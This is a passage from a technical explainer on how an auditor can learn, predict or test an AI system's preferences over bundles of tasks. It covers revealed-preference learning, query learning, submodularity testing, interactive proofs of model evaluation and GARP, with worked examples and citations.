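1. On the first day, coding costs 3 credits, review costs 2 and the budget is 3. The agent does all of the review and a third of the coding. Review must therefore offer at least as much value per credit, so it is worth at least 2/3 as much as coding.
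2. On the second day, both cost 3 credits and the budget is again 3. The agent does only coding, so review is worth at most as much as coding.
3. On the third day, review costs half as much as coding. The observer can predict that the agent will do the review first, because a price ratio of 1/2 is below the lower bound of 2/3.
4. If review cost 0.9 times as much as coding, the observer couldn't tell which task would come first. The choice on such a day would narrow the range further.

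The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound of this kind for every pair of tasks. A prediction can fail only on a day when some pair's price ratio falls between its bounds and the agent does different amounts of the two tasks. After enough observations such days are rare, because common ones would probably have appeared in the log and narrowed the bounds. This argument no longer applies if the prices later come from a different distribution.

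For n tasks and an error of δ, the algorithm needs on the order of (n²/δ) × ln(n²/δ) observations. With twenty tasks and δ = 5%, that is about 72,000 if we ignore constant factors. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced the dependence on the number of tasks from n² to n. Their formula gives about 1,260 for the same example, again without constants. They also proved that no method can do much better in general.

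Their bounds on sample size still hold if the agent has to do each task completely or not at all, as in the bundles discussed so far. They also extend to an agent that sometimes departs from its usual preferences. If the best linear function mispredicts 10% of choices, the auditor can find one that mispredicts at most 10% + ε, but the number of observations then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent* gives a similar bound for an agent that takes at most k items, with the number of observations polynomial in k and the number of items.

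Zadimoghaddam and Roth also allow diminishing returns within each task, provided that tasks don't affect each other's value and that the returns don't change too abruptly. They divide each task into small steps and keep bounds on the ratios between the values of those steps. The prediction is then only approximately optimal, and finer steps require more observations.

### Choosing the prices

An auditor who can set the prices can find the exchange rate between two tasks exactly. Balcan and colleagues do this by bisection, without the graded reward that the previous section's procedure needed. The agent gets a budget of credits that it can spend only on tasks, and unspent credits are worth nothing to it. Suppose again that coding is worth 5 points and review 4, and that the auditor knows only that review is worth less than twice as much as coding.

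1. The auditor fixes the price of coding at 1 credit and makes every other task except review far too expensive.
2. The auditor sets the price of review at 1 credit, halfway between 0 and 2, with a budget too small to finish both tasks. The agent spends it on coding, so review is worth less than coding.
3. At a price of 0.5, the agent chooses review, which now offers 8 points per credit against 5. Review is therefore worth more than half as much as coding.
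4. The agent chooses review at 0.75 and coding at 0.875, so the exchange rate lies between those two prices. The true rate is 0.8.

The bisection can end with an exact answer because Balcan and colleagues assume that the values are fractions whose numerators and denominators have limited length. Two different fractions with denominators no larger than D are at least 1/D² apart, so a small enough interval contains only one. With twenty tasks and ten binary digits for each numerator and denominator, the algorithm needs at most about 780 choice queries. It finds only the ratios between values, because doubling every value wouldn't change any of the agent's choices.

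### Four families of utility functions

Balcan and colleagues compare choices with values for four families of utility functions, where x_j is the amount of task j and a_j is its unknown weight.

- **Linear:** the value is the sum of a_j × x_j. This is the additive case with fractional amounts.
- **Separable piecewise-linear concave:** each task has its own value curve, made of straight segments with falling slopes, and the values of the tasks are added. For example, the first half of the documentation may be worth 3 points per unit and the second half 1.
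- **Constant elasticity of substitution (CES):** the value is (Σ a_j × x_j^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ is at most 1. The function is linear at ρ = 1. Tasks are substitutes when ρ is positive, and complements when it is negative.
- **Leontief:** the value is the smallest of the ratios x_j / a_j, so the agent needs all tasks in fixed proportions. Extra code is worthless if the review doesn't keep up with it.

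In the table, n is the number of tasks, t is the number of bits in a parameter, k is the largest number of segments per task, and ε is the share of predictions that are wrong when the auditor learns from random samples. Queries chosen by the auditor recover the function exactly. Entries that grow with n omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| Family | Choices, random samples | Choices, chosen queries | Values, random samples | Values, chosen queries |
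|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | n/ε | n × t | n/ε | n |
| Piecewise-linear | k × n/ε if segment lengths are known | k × n × t | No bound given | k × n × t |
| CES | n/ε if ρ is known | 2 | n/ε if ρ is known | n if ρ is known |
| Leontief | 1 | 1 | n/ε | n |

Learning a linear function takes fewer queries when the auditor asks for values instead of choices, but CES and Leontief functions take far fewer queries with choices. A linear agent with a small budget spends it all on one task, so its choice reveals little more than which task offers more value per credit. A CES agent does some of every task, so the amounts in a single reply depend on all the weights.

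Suppose a CES agent does equal amounts of coding and review when they cost the same, and a quarter as much review as coding when review costs twice as much. The agent's review-to-coding weight ratio equals the price ratio times the quantity ratio raised to the power 1 − ρ. The first reply shows that the weights are equal, so the second gives 2 × (1/4)^(1 − ρ) = 1, or ρ = 0.5. The auditor can then predict that the agent will do a ninth as much review as coding if review costs three times as much.

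A third query at that price would test whether the agent belongs to the CES family. The auditor should make several such checks, because estimates from two replies are sensitive to small changes in those replies. If the second amount had been 0.3 instead of 0.25, the prediction for the third price would be about 0.15 instead of 0.11.

None of the four families contains the three-task system, in which coding interferes with review but not with documentation. Linear and piecewise-linear functions don't allow tasks to affect each other's value, and a CES function makes every pair of tasks substitute for each other in the same way. An auditor who fitted any of these families to the system would get a formula that makes some wrong predictions.

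### Asking whether a hypothesis is right everywhere

Learning theory addresses this problem directly with equivalence queries, in which the learner presents a complete hypothesis about the function and receives either "yes" or a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis is wrong. The learner can also make membership queries, which return the function's value on one input and so correspond to output queries. Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, use both to learn XOR bids. An XOR bid lists bundles with their values, and any unlisted bundle is worth as much as the most valuable listed bundle it contains.

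Suppose a system with twenty tasks gives 10 points to any bundle with both coding and security review, 2 points to any other bundle with documentation, and nothing to the rest. Its list has two entries, and the auditor can find them as follows.

1. The auditor proposes that every bundle is worth 0. The counterexample is the bundle of all twenty tasks, which is worth 10.
2. The auditor removes one task at a time and puts it back only if the value falls. After twenty output queries, only coding and review are left, so the auditor lists that pair at 10.
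3. The auditor proposes the new hypothesis. The counterexample is documentation with testing, worth 2, and removing tasks leaves documentation alone.
4. The auditor proposes the list with both entries, and the reply is "yes".

In general, if extra tasks never lower a bundle's value, learning a list of r bundles takes r + 1 equivalence queries and at most r × n output queries. The number of queries therefore depends on the length of the description needed to capture the system's preferences, but the auditor doesn't need to know in advance which tasks interact.

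The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Lahaie and Parkes note that an additive function needs only n terms as a polynomial but 2^n − 1 entries as an XOR bid. The reverse holds for a system that is satisfied by any one task, which needs 2^n − 1 polynomial terms but only n XOR entries. A polynomial for the three-task system has four terms, one for each task and one for the interference between coding and review. With twenty tasks and 25 terms, the algorithm that Lahaie and Parkes cite needs at most 502 equivalence queries and at most 175,350 output queries, the latter about a sixth of the number of bundles. The algorithm allows interactions in groups of any size. An auditor who assumes that only pairs interact needs 210 output queries.

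There may be no one who can answer an equivalence query. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* calls such queries "quite unnatural" for learning preferences. If a language model replies "yes, your description is right", that reply is only another self-report.

Random testing can replace an equivalence query. The auditor checks the hypothesis on randomly drawn bundles, as in the earlier test with 300 clean answers. Any mismatch is a counterexample, and the learner can continue as before. If there are no mismatches, the auditor accepts the hypothesis as right on all but a small share of bundles.

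Because the learner may test many hypotheses, the auditor has to divide the permitted 5% chance of a wrong certificate among the tests, for example by allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on. To limit the error rate to 1%, the first test then needs 368 clean answers, and each later test needs about 69 more than the one before. Every test must use fresh bundles. The final guarantee doesn't depend on the system having a short list, but without one the search may take too long to finish. Unlike an equivalence query, the random test can still miss a rare exception.

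Lahaie and Parkes replace equivalence queries with choice queries when dividing goods among several agents. The auctioneer learns about each agent with output queries until the learning algorithm needs an equivalence query. The auctioneer then computes the best division under the current hypotheses and offers each agent its share at prices based on those hypotheses. If every agent accepts, the division is optimal and the procedure ends. If an agent prefers another bundle at those prices, the hypothesis about that agent must be wrong about at least one of the two bundles, and the auctioneer can find out which with two output queries.

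For example, suppose the auditor believes the three-task system is additive and prices each non-empty bundle at 1 credit less than its predicted value. If the system were additive, each bundle would leave it 1 point ahead. The auditor offers coding with review for 8 credits, but the system prefers coding alone for 4 because the pair is worth only 6. An output query on the pair returns 6 instead of the predicted 9.

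If the auditor had offered coding with documentation for 6 credits, the system would have accepted, because it would gain 1 point and no other bundle would gain it more. It would have accepted even though the hypothesis is wrong about two bundles, so an acceptance is weaker than a "yes" to an equivalence query. Lahaie and Parkes can stop at this point because they need only an optimal division, but an auditor who wants to predict every choice can't stop here.

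Still, the auditor can learn something about every bundle from the acceptance. If the auditor confirms with an output query that coding with documentation is worth 7, then no bundle can be worth more than its predicted value, because the system would have gained more than 1 point by choosing such a bundle instead. Two queries are therefore enough to rule out that any bundle is worth more than the sum of its parts, and two would also be enough with twenty tasks. As with any choice query, this assumes that the system finds its best option.

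In this example, each bundle's price is the sum of its tasks' values minus 1, so the prices are easy to state even for a million bundles. The discount on each bundle means that these are not ordinary per-task prices. Lahaie and Parkes point out that this flexibility matters, because no method can handle XOR bids efficiently with value queries and ordinary per-item prices that are the same for every agent.

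### Systems that treat tasks as substitutes

Ordinary prices work better if the system treats tasks as substitutes. *Learning Strong Substitutes Demand via Queries* (Goldberg, Lock and Marmolejo-Cossío, 2020) studies buyers who can take several units of each good. The strong-substitutes property extends the substitutes property from the previous section to such buyers, and adds the condition that raising prices never increases the total number of units demanded. The property fails if review and documentation are useful to the system only together.

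Any such demand can be described by exactly one list of bids. Each bid sets a maximum price for each good and buys the good whose price is furthest below its maximum. For example, a bid of 5 for coding and 4 for review buys review when coding costs 4 credits and review costs 2. A bid's weight is the number of units it buys. Some demands require bids with negative weights, which cancel part of what other bids buy.

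If all weights are positive, Goldberg and colleagues can recover the list with a number of choice queries that grows linearly with the number of bids. If weights can be negative, the number grows as B log M + B^n for a fixed number n of goods, where B is the number of bids and M is the size of the largest price in them. They prove that no method can avoid this growth. With ten bids, B^n is 100 for two goods and 100,000 for five. An exact audit can therefore take too many queries to be practical, even when preferences have the strong-substitutes property.

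### Predictions from comparisons

An auditor who can ask only for comparisons can still learn to predict other comparisons. In *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016) draw random pairs of bundles and ask which is worth more. The predictor they learn can be wrong on up to a share ε of new pairs. For some families of value functions, it also has no guarantee on pairs whose values are too close.

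The algorithm first draws some random bundles as landmarks and ranks them by comparisons. For each pair of landmarks, it looks for a rule, made up of task weights and a threshold, that separates the sampled bundles ranked below the lower landmark from those ranked above the higher one. It keeps only rules that make no mistakes on the sample. To compare two new bundles, it searches for a rule that puts one below the threshold and the other above. Such a rule exists if the landmarks are far enough apart and a weighted sum, possibly raised to a power, approximates the true function well.

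The quality of that approximation determines which pairs the guarantee covers. For submodular functions in which extra tasks never lower the value, the values of the two bundles must differ by a factor on the order of √n, where n is the number of tasks. For twenty tasks, that is about 4.5. Balcan, Vitercik and White prove that no efficient method can reduce this factor much below the cube root of n. Such a certificate would not cover a choice between a bundle worth 8 points and one worth 6.

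The factor is smaller for nearly additive functions. If no task loses more than 20% of its stand-alone value when the system adds it to other tasks, a factor of 1.25 is enough. If tasks interact only in groups of up to k, the guarantee covers all pairs of bundles, however close their values. The number of sampled bundles then grows as n^k/ε². With n = 20 tasks, pairwise interactions and ε = 10%, that is about 40,000 bundles before constant and logarithmic factors, compared with 210 exact output queries under the same assumption.

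Yes/no questions can also reveal exchange rates if the options include lotteries. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, consider stakeholders who accept or reject random mixtures of possible AI deployments. An auditor could ask the system itself the same kind of question. Suppose the system rejects a guarantee of documentation, but accepts a lottery between coding and documentation only if the chance of coding is at least 40%, and one between review and documentation only if the chance of review is at least 50%. At these minimums, both lotteries just meet the same standard, so coding's advantage over documentation is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times review's.

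With m options, this method needs on the order of m × log(1/ε) questions to learn exactly which lotteries an agent accepts, if the agent's values are all multiples of ε. The method assumes that the agent judges a lottery by its average value. Each bundle counts as a separate option, so the method doesn't reduce the number of bundles to test unless the auditor also assumes something about how the tasks interact.

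Even when the auditor wants only the direction of each preference, the number of queries needed depends on how many other tasks can affect it. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) studies preferences that depend on context. For example, a system may prefer to add a security review only if the bundle includes coding. The learner compares bundles that differ in a single task. If each preference may depend on all the other tasks, a general lower bound implies that twenty tasks require at least about 435,000 queries, even if the learner can also ask equivalence queries. For preferences that each depend on at most one other task, the paper gives an algorithm that uses only comparisons and needs close to the fewest possible. Under certain assumptions about the errors, the algorithm still finds the exact preferences when some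 answers are wrong or missing.

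## Can an auditor check one property without learning every trade-off?

An auditor sometimes needs to check only one property of a system's preferences, without predicting every choice. For example, a customer who gives a system several tasks at once may only want to know whether the tasks compete, so that each one adds less value when the system has others to do. This is the yes/no question of whether the utility function is submodular. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how many queries it takes to answer such questions when the function is too large to read in full.

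### What a tester promises

A property tester is a randomised procedure that accepts any function with the property and rejects any function far from having it, each with probability at least 2/3. "Far" means that the distance to the nearest function with the property is at least ε, a threshold the auditor chooses in advance. Neither guarantee covers functions that lack the property but are closer to it than ε.

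This gap makes a quick test conceivable, since an auditor who had to catch every violation would have to ask about every bundle. The resulting certificate is weaker, because a pass shows only that the function is less than ε away from having the property.

Some testers never reject a function that has the property, so their only possible error is to accept one that is far from having it. The probability that three independent runs all accept such a function is at most (1/3)^3, or 3.7%. If a system passes all three, the auditor can therefore certify it at 95% confidence.

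### Share of bundles or size of change

*Is submodularity testable?* (Seshadhri and Vondrák, 2010) measures a function's distance from submodularity as the share of bundles whose values would have to change to make it submodular. In the earlier variant of the three-task system, coding and review are worth 12 as a pair, and all three tasks are worth 14. Lowering the pair to 9 and all three to 11 would make the function submodular, and no change to a single value would. The distance is therefore two of the eight bundles, or 25%.

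*Testing submodularity and other properties of valuation functions* (Blais and Bommireddi, 2016) measures the average size of the change instead. In the simplest version, this is the mean absolute difference over all bundles, which here is (3 + 3)/8 = 0.75 points. The paper's theorems assume values between 0 and 1, so we would divide by the largest value, 14, and get about 0.054.

The two distances can give very different results. If the pair were worth 9.01 and all three tasks together 11.01, a quarter of the values would still have to change, but the average change would be only 0.0025 points. A certificate based on the share of values would not distinguish this system from the one with the pair at 12. An auditor who certifies the average change would pass this system, but one who allowed an average of 0.1 would also pass a system that is wrong by 10 points on 1% of its bundles. If an auditor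 writes "close to submodular" without naming the distance, the customer can't tell which of these risks remains.

### The four-bundle inequality

To test submodularity, the auditor picks a bundle X and two tasks i and j outside it, and asks for four values. A submodular function f satisfies

f(X with i) + f(X with j) ≥ f(X) + f(X with i and j).

In other words, task i adds at least as much to X as it does to X with j included. The four bundles form a "square", and Palit and Yoshida (2026), in *Submodularity Is Barely Testable*, call the left side minus the right side its slack. They prove that a function is submodular exactly when no square has negative slack. If no square has negative slack and we grow a small bundle into a larger one by adding one task at a time, the contribution of task i doesn't rise at any step.

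Three tasks make six squares. The original system passes all of them.

| Tasks added | Starting bundle | Inequality | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and S | None | 5 + 4 ≥ 0 + 6 | 3 |
| C and S | D | 7 + 6 ≥ 2 + 8 | 3 |
| C and D | None | 5 + 2 ≥ 0 + 7 | 0 |
| C and D | S | 6 + 6 ≥ 4 + 8 | 0 |
| S and D | None | 4 + 2 ≥ 0 + 6 | 0 |
| S and D | C | 6 + 7 ≥ 5 + 8 | 0 |

In the variant with the pair at 12, the first two squares each have a slack of −3. They share no bundles, so changing one bundle's value can't repair both. Either square alone proves a violation. The four outputs 0, 5, 4 and 12 are enough, whatever the other bundles are worth.

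There is no equally short proof that violations are absent. If the auditor leaves out a bundle, some value for it would create a violation in one of the squares containing it, so an exact certificate again requires all 2^n outputs. With twenty tasks, there are 49,807,360 squares.

Noisy answers complicate the test. An additive system has a slack of exactly zero in every square, so random errors would push about half of the measured slacks below zero. If each output has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a point, the slack has a standard deviation of 1 point. Among 300 squares with no bundles in common, an additive system has a 33% chance of producing at least one slack of −3 or lower. An auditor who finds such a square should ask about its four bundles again and judge it by the new answers alone.

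Rounding can also create apparent violations. If coding and review are worth 1.4 each and 2.8 together, a grader who uses whole numbers reports 1, 1 and 3. Rounding four values to whole numbers can shift the slack by up to 2 points, so the auditor should disregard violations smaller than that.

### Evidence that doesn't form a square

An auditor's log of old test results may contain no complete square. The auditor can then check whether any choice of the missing values would make the whole function submodular. If none would, the logged results already prove that the function is not submodular. Bhaskar and Kumar (2018) study this problem for several properties in *Partial Function Extension with Applications to Learning and Property Testing*.

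Suppose the log for the variant system shows 0 for the empty bundle, 5 for coding, 6 for review with documentation and 14 for all three tasks. Submodularity requires the values of any two bundles to add up to at least the value of their union plus the value of their overlap. Here 5 + 6 is less than 14 + 0, so no submodular function fits the log, even though these bundles don't form a square (coding and review with documentation differ in all three tasks).

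An auditor can't learn anything about whether a function is submodular from a log in which no tested bundle contains another. Bhaskar and Kumar show that any values in such a log extend to a submodular function. This holds even if the auditor tests all 184,756 bundles of ten tasks out of twenty, but no bundles of other sizes. A benchmark that always sets the same number of tasks has this flaw.

The extension may be odd, though. Suppose coding with review is worth 12, and documentation is worth 1 when paired with either coding or review. A submodular function can fit these values if each single task is worth 100 and all three together are worth −98. An auditor who assumes that extra tasks never lower the value, and that the empty bundle is worth 0, can rule this out. Since coding with documentation is worth 1, coding alone is worth at most 1, and review alone is worth at most 1 for the same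 reason. Coding with review could then be worth at most 2 in a submodular system, not 12.

Proving a violation can also require a very large number of answers. Seshadhri and Vondrák construct a set of values, exponentially large in the number of tasks, that no submodular function fits, though one would fit if any single value were removed. By contrast, if a set of answers violates monotonicity, the property that extra tasks never lower the value, two of those answers are enough to prove it, because some bundle is worth less than a smaller bundle it contains.

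### Counting the outputs

Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld first raised the problem of testing submodularity, and their results cover a small number of tasks that each come in many amounts. According to *Lower Bounds for Testing Properties of Functions on Hypergrid Domains*, they could test whether a function of one quantity is convex with a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of the number of amounts. For documentation in 1,024 possible lengths, the logarithm is 10. Applying the same test to the negated function checks for diminishing returns within a task. They also studied two such tasks at once, where the values of a submodular function form a table called a Monge matrix.

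Seshadhri and Vondrák studied the case of many tasks that the system either does or doesn't do. Their tester picks random squares and rejects if one has negative slack. It never rejects a submodular function, but they also had to show that a function far from submodular has enough violated squares for the tester to find one.

The argument works by repairing violated squares one at a time. Suppose the square that starts from bundle X has a slack of −3. Lowering the value of X by 3 repairs it, but can break other squares that contain X. Lowering the values of X and every bundle inside X by 3 repairs the square without breaking any others. If few squares are violated, these repairs change few values, so the function was already close to submodular. Counting the changes shows that (1/ε)^k random squares are enough, where k is about √n × log n.

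That is far fewer than 2^n when n is very large, but not for any list of tasks an auditor is likely to have. For twenty tasks and ε = 0.5%, the formula gives about 10^31 squares if we ignore constant factors, so asking about every bundle would take fewer questions. The formula falls below the number of bundles only at about 4,000 tasks.

An auditor can still draw 300 random squares, which takes at most 1,200 outputs. If none is violated, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all squares are. This certificate is valid, but it doesn't bound how far the function is from submodular. Seshadhri and Vondrák prove that, for large n, a function can be 1% away from submodular even when fewer than one square in about four billion is violated.

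One of their examples, adapted here to twenty tasks, shows how that can happen. It has two special tasks and eighteen ordinary ones, nine of which form the target set z.

- With neither special task, a bundle is worth the number of its ordinary tasks.
- With one special task, it is worth the number of ordinary tasks in which it differs from z.
- With both, it is worth 1 minus the number of its ordinary tasks.

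Only one of the 49,807,360 squares is violated, the one that starts from z and adds the two special tasks. Its values are 9 for z, 0 with either special task, and −8 with both, so the slack is 0 + 0 − 9 + 8 = −1. Raising one of the zeros to 1 would repair it, but adding two ordinary tasks to the bundle whose value was raised would then give a square with values 1, 1, 1 and 2, and slack 1 + 1 − 1 − 2 = −1. Each repair forces others, and at least 512 values have to change in total.

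Until recently, the best lower bound on the number of queries grew only as n²/log n, so a fast test remained possible. Palit and Yoshida have now shown that a tester needs at least 2^(√n/5) queries when n is large and ε is below 10^−8. The bound holds even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers and can make both kinds of error.

Their proof uses two families of functions that an auditor can hardly tell apart, one submodular and the other very likely not. There are again two special tasks, and the other tasks are split into two halves. Each possible selection from a half has a code that depends partly on the selected tasks and is partly random. In the non-submodular family, adding the two special tasks violates a square only if the codes of the two selections match, and random offsets keep any single answer from revealing the difference. If n = 2m² + 2, an auditor who makes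 q queries finds a match with probability at most q²/2^m. With 802 tasks, m is 20, so an auditor who makes 100 queries finds a match less than 1% of the time.

The theorem matters little for a short list of tasks, because the bound is 16 queries for 400 tasks and reaches a million only at 10,000. It also doesn't cover an auditor who is satisfied with catching functions at a distance of 1%. The violations in the proof are too small to show up in any scored output. A submodular function and its non-submodular counterpart differ by 2^(1−n) on a quarter of the bundles and agree on the rest. Palit and Yoshida note that their functions take very many different values. If values are whole numbers from 0 to a small maximum, testers with a polynomial number of queries exist.

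Monotonicity, meaning that extra tasks never lower the value, is much easier to test. *Improved Testing Algorithms for Monotonicity* (Dodis, Goldreich and colleagues, 1999) gives a test that uses on the order of n/ε queries times the logarithm of the number of possible values. For twenty tasks, ε = 1% and values from 0 to 15, that is about 8,000 queries before constant factors. Several methods in the previous sections assume monotonicity, and an auditor can check that assumption with a reasonable number of queries.

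### Tests for the average size of violations

Those violations are too small to prevent a certificate about average change. Blais and Bommireddi showed that the number of queries for such a test need not depend on the number of tasks, n. They build on a theorem by Feldman and Vondrák, which shows that any submodular function with values between 0 and 1 is close on average to one that depends on only a limited number of tasks, and that this limit depends on ε but not on n.

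1. The tester asks for the values of some random bundles.
2. It puts two tasks in the same group if they appear in exactly the same sampled bundles.
3. It adds and removes the tasks of a group at random to measure how much the group affects the value, and keeps the few groups that matter most.
4. It checks whether the sampled values fit a submodular function of those groups.

The tester doesn't have to identify which task in a group is responsible, which avoids queries whose number would grow with n. The same method works for additive functions and for several kinds of substitutes. In *Testing k-submodularity* (2026), Haris and Palit extended it to systems that can do each task in one of k ways or leave it out.

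The number of queries can be very large even though it doesn't depend on n. It is about 2^(1/ε²), which is 65,536 for an average error of 25% of the scale and about 10^30 for 10%, ignoring further factors in the exponent. Palit and Yoshida describe an earlier test by Feldman and Vondrák that does better when distance is the mean absolute change. Its query count has a main term of about 2^(1/ε), or 1,024 at 10%, and another term that grows with log n.

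For twenty tasks, an auditor may do better by guessing a simple form for the function. The previous section described how to use 210 outputs to learn a function in which only pairs of tasks interact, and then check it on 300 random bundles. In such a function, the slack of a square is the negative of the correction for its two tasks. If any of the 190 corrections is positive, the auditor has found a violated square, which proves that the system is not submodular. If none is positive and all 300 checks match, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the system's values would have to change to make it submodular.

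This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because a tester has to accept every submodular function, and the 510 queries may be inconclusive if the system is submodular but larger groups of tasks interact.

### What comparisons can't test

All the tests of submodularity above need outputs. The original three-task system shows why comparisons aren't enough. If we replace each value v by 2^v, every bundle keeps its rank, so the answers to all comparisons stay the same.

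| Bundle | v | 2^v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 32 |
| S | 4 | 16 |
| D | 2 | 4 |
| C and S | 6 | 64 |
| C and D | 7 | 128 |
| S and D | 6 | 64 |
| C, S and D | 8 | 256 |

With the new values, coding adds 31 to the empty bundle but 48 to review alone. The six slacks, in the order of the earlier table, are −17, −68, −93, −144, −45 and −96. Every pair of tasks is now complementary, whereas before the tasks in each pair were either substitutes or didn't affect each other.

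The same method works for any system in which every added task raises the value. Suppose each added task raises it by at least 1 point.

1. The bundle X with both i and j is worth at least 1 point more than X with either task alone.
2. One more point doubles 2^v, so the new value of X with both tasks is at least twice as high as that of X with either one. It is therefore at least as high as those two values added together.
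3. The new value of X itself is positive, so the slack is negative.

If the smallest gain is d points instead of 1, 2^(v/d) has the same effect. The function −2^(−v/d) also keeps the ranking but makes every slack positive. A ranking in which more is always better is therefore consistent with both complements and substitutes. No number of comparisons from such a ranking can refute either property, although two comparisons can refute additivity.

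Chambers and Echenique (2006), in *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, prove the result for supermodular functions in a more general setting, which includes goods that come in several amounts. Economists had long used supermodularity to express that two goods go together, like coffee and sugar. The result implies that a consumer's ranking can't show that goods go together in this sense, because wanting more of everything is enough to make the ranking fit a supermodular function. *Infinite supermodularity and preferences* extends the finding to a much stronger form of the property.

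Choices from a budget don't help either. Chambers and Echenique show that if the system can spend its credits only on tasks, its choices either fit no utility function or fit a supermodular one. They also give an example of choices that fit a supermodular function and a concave one, but no function that is both. An auditor can therefore test supermodularity and concavity together, but not separately.

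Comparisons can sometimes rule out supermodularity if an extra task can make things worse, as it might for an assistant with little time. Suppose the system prefers coding (C) to doing nothing, but prefers review alone (S) to review with coding (CS). Then u(C) > u(none) and u(S) > u(CS). Adding the two inequalities gives u(C) + u(S) > u(none) + u(CS), which no supermodular function allows. *Supermodularity and preferences* (Chambers and Echenique, 2009) shows that conflicts of this general kind are the only obstacle to representing the preferences with a supermodular function when the value never falls, or never rises, as the bundle grows. When the value never falls, the conflict involves a tie, which plain comparisons can't establish.

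A graded reward like the one described earlier also solves the problem. In the variant where the pair is worth 12, the system would rather have 5.5 credits than do the coding and 4.5 credits than do the review, but it would rather do both tasks than have 10 credits. The tasks' separate values therefore add up to less than 10, while the pair is worth more than 10, so these three comparisons refute submodularity. Choice queries can also refute it if the system values the credits it keeps.

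### Help from the developer

The developer can do much of the work by publishing a list of values and pair corrections for its system. The auditor can then see whether any correction is positive, and needs only the 300 random checks. But if the developer claims only that the published function predicts the system's choice on 90% of jobs, some mismatches are expected, so the auditor has to estimate how often they occur. Halving the margin of error of that estimate takes four times as many jobs.

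Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) show in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* how an auditor can shift most of this work to the model's owner without trusting the owner. The auditor must accept a claimed rate if it is off by at most ε_c and reject it if it is off by more than ε_f. If the gap between these limits is g = ε_f − ε_c, the owner makes on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor on the order of 1/g.

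The simplest version uses spot checks. Suppose the auditor wants to accept the 90% claim if it is off by at most 1 percentage point and reject it if it is off by more than 5. Then g is 4 points.

1. The auditor picks 10,000 random jobs, and the owner reports for each one whether the prediction was right.
2. The auditor rejects the claim unless the reported rate is within 2 points of 90%.
3. The auditor then repeats 160 of the evaluations, chosen at random, and rejects the claim if any report was false.

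If the true rate is off by more than 5 points, the rate among the 10,000 jobs is almost certainly off by more than 4. To pass the second step, the owner would then have to falsify more than 2% of the reports, and the chance that 160 checks would miss every false report is at most 4%. An auditor without help would need about 860 evaluations to be equally sure. If all the margins were ten times smaller, the auditor would need about 1,600 checks with help and 86,000 without.

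The owner must send all the reports before learning which ones the auditor will check, and must not change the model in the meantime. Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor needs at least roughly 1/g evaluations, and that the two parties together need at least roughly 1/g².

Both parties must also judge the same job in the same way. If their evaluations differ by κ on average, the more elaborate protocol of Couteau and colleagues works as long as g is more than 2κ. With g at 4 points and disagreement on 1% of yes/no verdicts, the auditor's count rises from about 25 to about 100, ignoring constant factors. At 2%, g is no longer more than 2κ, so the guarantee fails. Disagreement could easily reach that level if a language model answers the same question differently each time.

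A claim qualifies if the auditor can write it as the average of a fixed rule over a distribution of inputs. Couteau and colleagues give accuracy, the rate of harmful outputs, average ratings and robustness to typical changes in the input as examples. Fairness criteria that compare two groups also qualify, because they combine several such averages. Among claims about trade-offs, "the published function predicts 90% of choices" and "fewer than 1% of random squares are violated" qualify. "The system is submodular" does not, because it must hold for every square.

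The savings also depend on where the jobs come from. If a public program generates them, a lottery draw can determine the list after the owner has settled on the model, and any number of auditors can check the same reports. If the jobs must come from real use, each auditor still has to collect on the order of 1/g² of them and saves only on the evaluations.

A certificate from generated jobs holds only for those jobs unless the auditor can show that real ones are similar. If the probability of any event differs by at most 2 percentage points between generated and real jobs, a rate over all jobs shifts by at most 2 points. But for the rate within a kind of job that makes up 10% of the generated set, the bound of Couteau and colleagues allows a shift of up to 50 points.

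## Do the system's choices fit a single set of preferences?

The methods for predicting choices assume that the system chooses as if it had a utility function. An auditor can test that assumption by varying the prices of the tasks across choice queries and checking whether one set of preferences could produce all the answers. Economists developed this test to study shoppers, and researchers have recently applied it to language models.

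### Two choices that contradict each other

Suppose a system has 10 credits to spend on coding and security review, and can do any amount of each. We write (4, 2) for 4 units of coding and 2 of review. On day one, a unit of coding costs 2 credits and a unit of review costs 1, and the system picks (4, 2). On day two the prices are swapped, and it picks (2, 4). Each choice cost the full 10 credits on the day the system made it, when the other would have cost 8.

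If more of a task is always better, no utility function u can explain both choices.

1. On the first day, the system could have bought (2, 4) and spent the remaining 2 credits on another unit of coding, for a total of (3, 4). It picked (4, 2), so u(4, 2) ≥ u(3, 4).
2. More is better, so u(3, 4) > u(2, 4). Therefore u(4, 2) > u(2, 4).
3. On the second day, the system could have had (4, 3) but picked (2, 4), so u(2, 4) ≥ u(4, 3) > u(4, 2).
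4. The last two lines contradict each other.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including those across a chain of choices. A chosen bundle x is directly revealed preferred to y if y cost no more than x when the system chose x. It is revealed preferred to y if a chain of direct revealed preferences leads from x to y. GARP requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, then x cost at least as much as y when the system chose y.

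### What a pass means

By Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, a set of recorded choices satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and increasing utility function fits them all. A function fits if every chosen bundle has at least as high a value as anything else the system could afford at the time. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives the equivalent calculation. The auditor looks for a value u for each chosen bundle and a positive number λ for each day, which we can think of as the worth of an extra credit. For any two days s and t, the numbers must satisfy

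u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of bundle s at day t's prices − spending on day t).

In the example, this gives u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

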